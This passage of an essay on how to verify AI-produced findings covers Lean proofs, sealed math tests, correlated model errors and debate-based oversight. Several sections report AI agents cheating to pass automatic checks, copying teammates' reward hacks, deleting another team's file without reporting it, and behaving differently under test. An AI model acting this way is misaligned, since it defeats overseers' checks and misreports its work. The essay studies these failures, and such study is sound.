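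In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard's short Lean version looks right, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

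Here the mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the false version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a definition accidentally describes objects that cannot exist, any theorem about them is true and Lean will accept the proof.

A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the paper's main claim. In one of its October papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the paper's Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the attached Lean code could easily have assumed that the computer had checked the main result.

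Some theorem statements are too long to check easily. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's program proved the theorem. His argument is reasonable, because an error in the list would probably have made the theorem false, though it is weaker than a proof that the definitions are right.

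People also need to check which axioms a proof uses. An author can add an unproved claim as an axiom, or type "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will let later proofs rely on it. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students a command that lists every axiom a proof uses, so they can see whether it depends on an unproved claim. The invariant subspace proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept.

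No checker can determine whether a result is new or important. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers. In 2025 OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found published answers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in the field so far, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that it interests mostly specialists and does not settle the more practical question of whether P equals NP.

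### Sealed problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set up First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) says the aim was to find out whether a model was reasoning or remembering. OpenAI published attempts at all ten and, after hearing from experts, believed that at least five were right. In June the organisers ran a second batch. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got "six or seven" of the ten basically right.

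First Proof's sealed answers resemble CASP's, but the marking is less clear-cut. CASP's assessors can compute a score from a measured structure, whereas First Proof needs experts to read each argument and decide whether a gap is serious. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without experts. The February test's rules forbade human mathematical help, but OpenAI's models had worked with feedback from experts, so five out of ten is hard to interpret as a score for the model alone. With only ten problems, one disputed proof changes the result by 10 percentage points.

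A computer can grade proofs if the models write them in Lean. Epoch AI reports results for ProofBench, a set of 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. A model gets credit only if its proof passes the checker, so grading doesn't depend on assessors' judgement, although someone still has to write each formal statement correctly.

Secrecy also has a different purpose in mathematics. Biologists want to know how accurate a model will be on other proteins, and a good prediction is very little evidence of that if the structure was leaked. A checked proof is still a proof even if the model copied it. In mathematics, sealed problems are useful for estimating how often a model's *unchecked* proofs are right, and in 2026 mathematicians suddenly had hundreds of unchecked proofs.

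### The October release

On 21 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public. The group can only advise OpenAI, which makes the decisions.

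OpenAI released the results on 6 October as 722 papers, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that, on the group's advice, OpenAI set out rules for revising and citing the papers. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but it is only a lower limit on their error rate, because people had read so few of them. Among 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code did not state the main theorem. In mid-November he wrote that nobody had yet done the basic tests for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

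The papers were slow to read. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. Her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) as saying the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's Astra model to assemble the key claims, which were scattered across the paper. This proof had a Lean certificate, so she was reading to understand it. When a paper has no certificate, reading it this way is also the only way to find out whether the result is true.

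Some researchers do that labour before they publish. In November Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the minimum-weight network that connects a set of points. GPT-6.2 Astra had supplied the main ideas, and the three researchers verified the argument, then simplified it. By contrast, Axiom's system first produces a checked proof, and mathematicians then write an explanation. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that journals have accepted some of Axiom's results.

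### Why a certificate stops at the equations

In September 2026 OpenAI also proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company released a Lean version of the proof that anyone can check. Engineers use these equations for real air and water, but they treat a fluid as continuous, and water consists of molecules, so the theorem does not mean that water in a pipe could ever move infinitely fast.

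A formal proof is the strictest form of verification, but it provides no validation. Someone could prove in Lean that Hartree–Fock theory predicts that fluorine molecules fall apart, even though real ones hold together. A proof that a designed protein binds its target would have to assume something about how proteins behave, and only measurements can justify that assumption.

Formal checks could still help with the mathematical part of a scientific calculation. The Berkeley program did not sample ST2 water correctly, so an attempt to prove that it did would have failed, and might have exposed the faulty velocities years earlier.

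## Which practices carry over to AI findings, and which do not

People can check a mathematical proof objectively, which *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026) calls unusual in most other disciplines. Many important claims have no proof to check and no experiment that could settle them in time. Suppose an AI system forecasts that a city's sea wall will be too low by 2076. The city has to decide within a few years whether to raise the wall, long before anyone can measure the sea level in 2076. Or suppose one AI system examines another that is about to run a power grid, and reports that it will not do serious damage in any situation it is likely to face. Engineers cannot test it in every situation, and the worst ones would be too dangerous to try.

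Chemists who calculate reaction barriers are used to working without a direct check, so they rely on test sets, error bars, independent programs, blind challenges, and open code and data. Each practice depended on a condition that chemists could usually meet, but some of those conditions do not hold for the sea wall and the power grid.

### Test sets need similar cases

A test set helps a chemist with a new molecule only if the molecule resembles the ones in the set. Chemists have good reason to expect some resemblance, because every molecule obeys the Schrödinger equation and most of their programs calculate the same thing, the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Even so, B3LYP proved much less accurate for larger molecules.

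An AI system may answer questions about tax law, proteins and the sea. No single equation links these subjects, so an average score of 90 percent on a thousand mixed questions is a poor guide to whether the next answer is right.

It is better to test an AI system on one subject, and its forecasts can be tested with questions that resolve within days or months. Rathkopf notes that the AI weather model GenCast matches or beats the leading European forecasting system on several standard measures. GenCast forecasts up to 15 days ahead, so meteorologists can compare hundreds of its forecasts with the actual weather every year. But next week's water level on a coast depends mostly on the tides and the wind, while the level in 2076 depends on how quickly ice sheets melt and how much fuel people burn, so a system that is excellent at forecasting next week's level could still be poor at forecasting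 the level in 2076.

Safety claims run into a limit on the number of tests. If a system fails in a fraction r of situations, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If a system fails at rate r, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After a thousand such tests, the system could still fail up to 3 times per thousand decisions, or 30 times a day if it makes 10,000 decisions a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

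The tests must also resemble the situations the system will meet, but they may not include a rare combination of storms and broken equipment. Generating test situations at random, as Grimme did with molecules, may partly solve this problem because it can produce situations that no expert would think of.

### Error bars need outcomes

Chemists can check whether their error bars are calibrated by comparing many predictions with reference values. A forecast of a single event in 2076 can't be checked this way yet, and good calibration over short periods may not hold over longer ones.

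Suppose two systems forecast sea level one year ahead, each with a typical error of 1 centimetre. The first system's errors are independent from year to year, so they partly cancel, and after 50 years the total is typically √50, or about 7 centimetres. The second system has the trend wrong by 1 centimetre a year, so its error after 50 years is 50 centimetres. Both systems have the same record after one year. After ten years, their typical errors would be about 3 and 10 centimetres, so a decade of forecasts would begin to separate them, but the city may not be able to wait that long.

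Asking the same AI system a question many times and measuring the spread of its answers does not solve this problem. As with repeated simulations, the spread would not reveal an error that all the answers share.

The kind of analysis that Coveney's team did on the epidemic model CovidSim carries over better, provided the system lists the assumptions behind its forecast, such as the rate of melting, and doesn't give only a number. Engineers can then vary each assumption over a plausible range and see which ones determine whether the wall is high enough, without waiting for 2076.

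### Agreement between models that share their mistakes

Agreement between density functional programs is strong evidence because separate teams wrote most of them. Language models from different companies are less independent, since their developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods.

Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance if three wrong answers were equally likely. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best models as checkers does not make their errors independent.

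Suppose three models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.1 percent of the questions. If half of each model's errors come from a shared source, such as the same mistake in their training text, all three are wrong on at least 5 percent, which is fifty times as many. Adding a fourth or fifth model with the same flaw would not bring the share of questions that every model gets wrong below 5 percent.

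AI systems that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 AI agents, based on six leading models, could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on new problems, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen an empty record.

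Vaid's experiments are about copying, so they do not measure errors that come from similar training. But they support keeping AI checkers apart, as Anthropic did with the two laboratories that measured its protein designs. Using different kinds of checkers also helps. A physical model of the ice sheets and a statistical analysis of old tide records could both be wrong about 2076, but they are less likely than two language models to be wrong for the same reason.

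Disagreement between models is useful even when they share many errors. If one model predicts that a wall will hold and another predicts that it will not, one of them is wrong, however similar their training was. Chemists noticed the problem with large flat molecules in the same way, when coupled cluster theory and diffusion Monte Carlo gave conflicting results for them.

### Blind tests need a sealed answer

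CASP works because experimenters measure each protein's shape within months, and nobody outside a few laboratories knows the answer before then. Forecasters don't know the sea level of 2076 either, but the organisers of a blind challenge would have to wait half a century to score their predictions. They could instead hold rounds on parts of the problem, such as how much ice Greenland will lose next year. Good results would be evidence for that part of the forecast.

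For safety claims, people can create a sealed answer by planting a fault in an AI system and seeing whether an AI reviewer finds it without being told what it is. A reviewer that misses the planted faults is not good enough, but even one that finds them all may miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

Another weakness of blind tests is that an AI system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas a density functional program gives the same energy in both. An AI system may also pass a test without doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space, but deleted a large file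 that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The small differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance, so how much to trust a test result depends a good deal on which model took the test. The figures include only the cheating that Gray Swan recognised. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

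Cheating also distorts tests of what a model can do, because a model that exploits a flaw in a difficult task can appear to have an ability it lacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

### What open code can reveal

Access to the Berkeley program settled the dispute over supercooled water because the fault was in one step that a person could read and change. Publishing a neural network's weights lets outsiders rerun it and test it on their own questions, but it rarely lets them find the step that went wrong, since the reason for a bad answer may be spread over millions of weights. The developers of many of the strongest systems do not publish the weights.

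Openness carries over much better to the work an AI system produces. Suppose the system predicts that the wall will be too low and also writes a program that calculates the sea level from stated rates of warming and melting. Engineers can then read the program, correct it and run it with other inputs. They don't need to know how the network came to write it, just as nobody needs to know how a theorist guessed a trial wave function. Choosing the inputs still takes judgement, but the engineers can see which ones were used.

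Openness can also conflict with blind testing. Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. CASP avoids the conflict by using new targets for every round, an option that forecasters of distant events lack.

### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose, then, that people combine these practices into one fairly good check. It passes 95 percent of true claims and only 5 percent of false ones. It might seem to follow that 95 percent of the claims it passes are true, but the real share depends on how many of the claims were true to begin with. If t of every 1,000 claims are true, the share of accepted claims that are true is

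0.95t / [0.95t + 0.05(1,000 − t)]

| True claims in 1,000 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95 |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68 |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28 |

The check is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but false claims are so common there that the few that pass outnumber the true claims that pass. The check is still very useful for ruling claims out, since 931 of the 932 claims it rejects in that row are false.

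AI systems may push science towards the last row. Cory-Wright argues in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that these systems can now generate hypotheses faster than researchers can test them. If a researcher used to propose ten carefully chosen ideas and now asks a system for a thousand, a smaller share will probably be true. The same check then gives less reliable results.

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If 20 of 1,000 claims are true, about 18 true claims and 2 or 3 false ones would pass both checks, so 88 percent of the accepted claims would be true. If the second check makes many of the same mistakes as the first and passes half of the false claims that the first one missed, only 42 percent of the accepted claims would be true. Checks by two similar language models may be closer to the second case.

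The share of false claims that pass the check can also rise above 5 percent. If an AI system produces many versions of a claim and submits only those that pass, it is in effect searching for the check's mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 claims were true and the check passed 20 percent of the false ones, only about a third of the accepted claims would be true.

Sumukh Aithal and colleagues tested a filter for errors in image-like data, and its figures happen to be similar. According to Rathkopf, it removed 95 percent of the invented outputs and kept the vast majority of the valid ones by discarding anything too far from the training examples. The data were artificial, including points drawn from eight separate clusters, so the researchers knew exactly which outputs were valid. In a real scientific problem, an output between the known clusters could be a mistake or a discovery, and the filter would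 discard both.

Claims that nobody can check pose a harder problem, because nobody knows the three numbers in the calculation. Measuring how many false claims a check lets through requires a collection of claims already known to be false. The calculation also requires the share of all the claims that are true, which chemists do not know even for GNoME's crystals. For 50-year forecasts, even a rough guess at that share would be hard to defend.

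### Weaker judges and stronger models

Researchers can measure such a check by trying it on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Several groups have done this to find out whether a person or a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger AI system.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested a method called debate. Two strong language models read a long text, and each argued for a different answer to a question about it. The judge, a person or a weaker model, saw only the arguments and the passages the debaters quoted. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time and model judges 76 percent. Without any help, they scored 60 and 48 percent, not far from the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, perhaps because it is easier to argue well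 for the truth when an opponent can quote the text.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on more kinds of question, including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable.

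These experiments serve as test sets for supervision, and as with any test set, new cases should resemble the old ones. Khan's judges were weak mainly because they could not see the text, and a short quotation could often supply the missing information. The results therefore apply fairly well when someone uses AI systems to check a report against thousands of pages of documents, such as the maintenance records of a power grid. They apply less well to a forecast for 2076, because no document contains the answer.

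In Khan's debates, one of the two answers was always right, but on an open question both debaters could be wrong. If they had learned the same false belief from their training data, neither would challenge it, and the judge would have no reason to suspect it.

Researchers could extend the evidence by widening the gap between judge and debaters in steps and checking whether the judge's accuracy holds, much as chemists enlarge a basis set. A steady result would be encouraging, but it would still cover only questions whose answers people already know. The models of 2024 were also far less capable than those of late 2026.

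### Is a good track record enough?

Philosophers disagree about what more people need, if anything, before they rely on an opaque system. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can justifiably rely on a simulation they cannot follow if they can show that it consistently gives reliable results. They call this view computational reliabilism. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, lists the kinds of evidence they accept:

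- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of the method's successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

The sources of this evidence must be reliable themselves. If an AI system does the validation, someone has to establish its record too.

The history of computational chemistry supports much of this view. Chemists adopted Becke's density functional before anyone could explain why it worked so well, and biologists accepted AlphaFold without knowing how it predicted protein structures. Koskinen rejects computational reliabilism as a complete account but agrees that it describes well how scientists use AI systems.

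Rathkopf replies that a track record alone is a precarious basis for trust, because past success does not guarantee success on unfamiliar problems. Generative models, which produce complex outputs such as protein structures or weather maps, have to work far outside their training examples. A protein of 100 amino acids could have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences, but the training set may contain only a few hundred thousand structures. These models also tend to get local details right more often than large-scale patterns, so a weather map may look plausible in every region but still break a law of physics overall.

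Rathkopf worries most about errors that change a scientist's conclusions and that nobody can anticipate, which he calls corrosive hallucinations. Errors that scientists can anticipate are much less harmful, because scientists know when to be careful. He thinks developers can let scientists anticipate most errors by building established theory into the training and by attaching confidence scores that warn users about doubtful parts of an output.

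His examples are AlphaFold and GenCast. AlphaFold 2's training can penalise structures with overlapping atoms or impossible bond lengths, though AlphaFold 3's developers dropped most of these penalties. GenCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with physics-based simulations. In both cases, the physical laws rest on evidence largely independent of the training examples, so a prediction consistent with both the laws and the examples has more support than the model's track record alone provides.

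This improves on counting successes, but it needs an established theory. Physics supplies part of one for the sea wall, since the water that enters the sea has to match the ice that melts on land. It supplies little for the power grid, because engineers know the laws that govern currents in a cable but have no comparable law for how an AI system will behave in a new situation.

### Someone to answer for the claim

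Koskinen objects to computational reliabilism on the grounds that scientists must trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, since they cannot repeat all of their colleagues' work. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, Koskinen separates this trust from mere reliance. Colleagues can betray our trust, as can the engineers who built a bridge we cross, whereas a rope we rely on can only fail.

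According to Koskinen, this chain of trust breaks with an opaque AI system, because even the developers do not know everything relevant about how it works. In one example, Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene as a toaster. Even after the experiment, it was not entirely clear why the patch worked. Nobody can take full, informed responsibility for a system that can fail in ways its makers do not foresee or fully understand.

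Surveys suggest that scientists distinguish relying on AI from trusting it. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) cites a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who worried about hallucinations rose from 51 to 64 percent.

Koskinen's standard may be too strict, however. Nobody can follow every step of a long molecular dynamics run either, and chemists still answer for the results. They can explain which force field they used, how they tested it and where it tends to fail. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) sets a standard that a person could meet in this way, defining accountability as the ability to describe what a claim is based on and respond to challenges. An engineer who had tested the sea-level program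 could do that without understanding the network that wrote it, but someone who had only copied the system's answer could not.

Hullman's practical concern is that if a paper's listed authors cannot explain its claims, a reader who finds a problem has nobody to consult. Accountability did some good in the A-Lab dispute. According to da Silva and colleagues, the dispute ended with a formal correction in *Nature*, in which the team acknowledged the limits of its work.

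Holding people accountable for a claim does not make it true, though. The Berkeley chemists defended their water simulations for years, and the simulations were wrong. Accountability mostly affects how soon people find an error and whether anyone corrects it. It works best when the error shows up while the people who vouched for the claim are still working. By 2076, most of the people who had vouched for the sea-level forecast would have retired or died.

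### A treatment that nobody understands

Tao has raised a different worry, that people who do not understand a finding may not notice that it passed its tests for the wrong reason. Hullman recounts a thought experiment that Tao posed in a public lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026. An AI system produces a cancer treatment with a formal certificate of correctness, and the treatment passes a phase 3 trial, the large trial that usually precedes approval, but no human understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking the treatment.

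Critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would welcome the treatment. This is hard to dispute as advice to that patient. Doctors have also used drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and general anaesthetics are still not fully understood.

Hullman thinks the critics missed the point of the scenario, which is that the system may have exploited a weakness in the trial itself. If the trial measured tumour size on scans after six months, a system that searched millions of molecules for one that would pass might find a drug that shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer. A doctor who understood how the drug worked might suspect this and ask for survival data. The formal certificate would not help, because it could prove only that the drug met the stated criterion. Older drugs carried less of this risk, since nobody had searched millions of candidates for the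 one most likely to pass a particular trial.

Tao sees the same problem in mathematics. The number of open problems solved used to be a reasonable measure of progress, because people generally had to develop new understanding to solve them. He argues that it is no longer a good measure now that AI systems can produce proofs in large numbers.

Researchers can guard against a gamed test by adding a different measure, as well as by understanding how the result came about. A second trial that measured survival would expose the imaginary drug even if nobody knew how it worked, and CASP's assessors add their own measures for a similar reason. But somebody has to think of the right measure, and knowing how the result might have come about helps. Nobody can safely run the most important trial on the power grid, so engineers rely more on imagining how the system could have passed the safer trials.

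That ability may fade if AI systems do most of the work. Da Silva and colleagues recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that when machines take over routine tasks, people are left to deal with rare and serious failures but lose the skills they need to do so. In an automated laboratory, experienced chemists can still draw on years of handling samples and instruments themselves, but young chemists who have only watched the robots may not notice when a result looks wrong.
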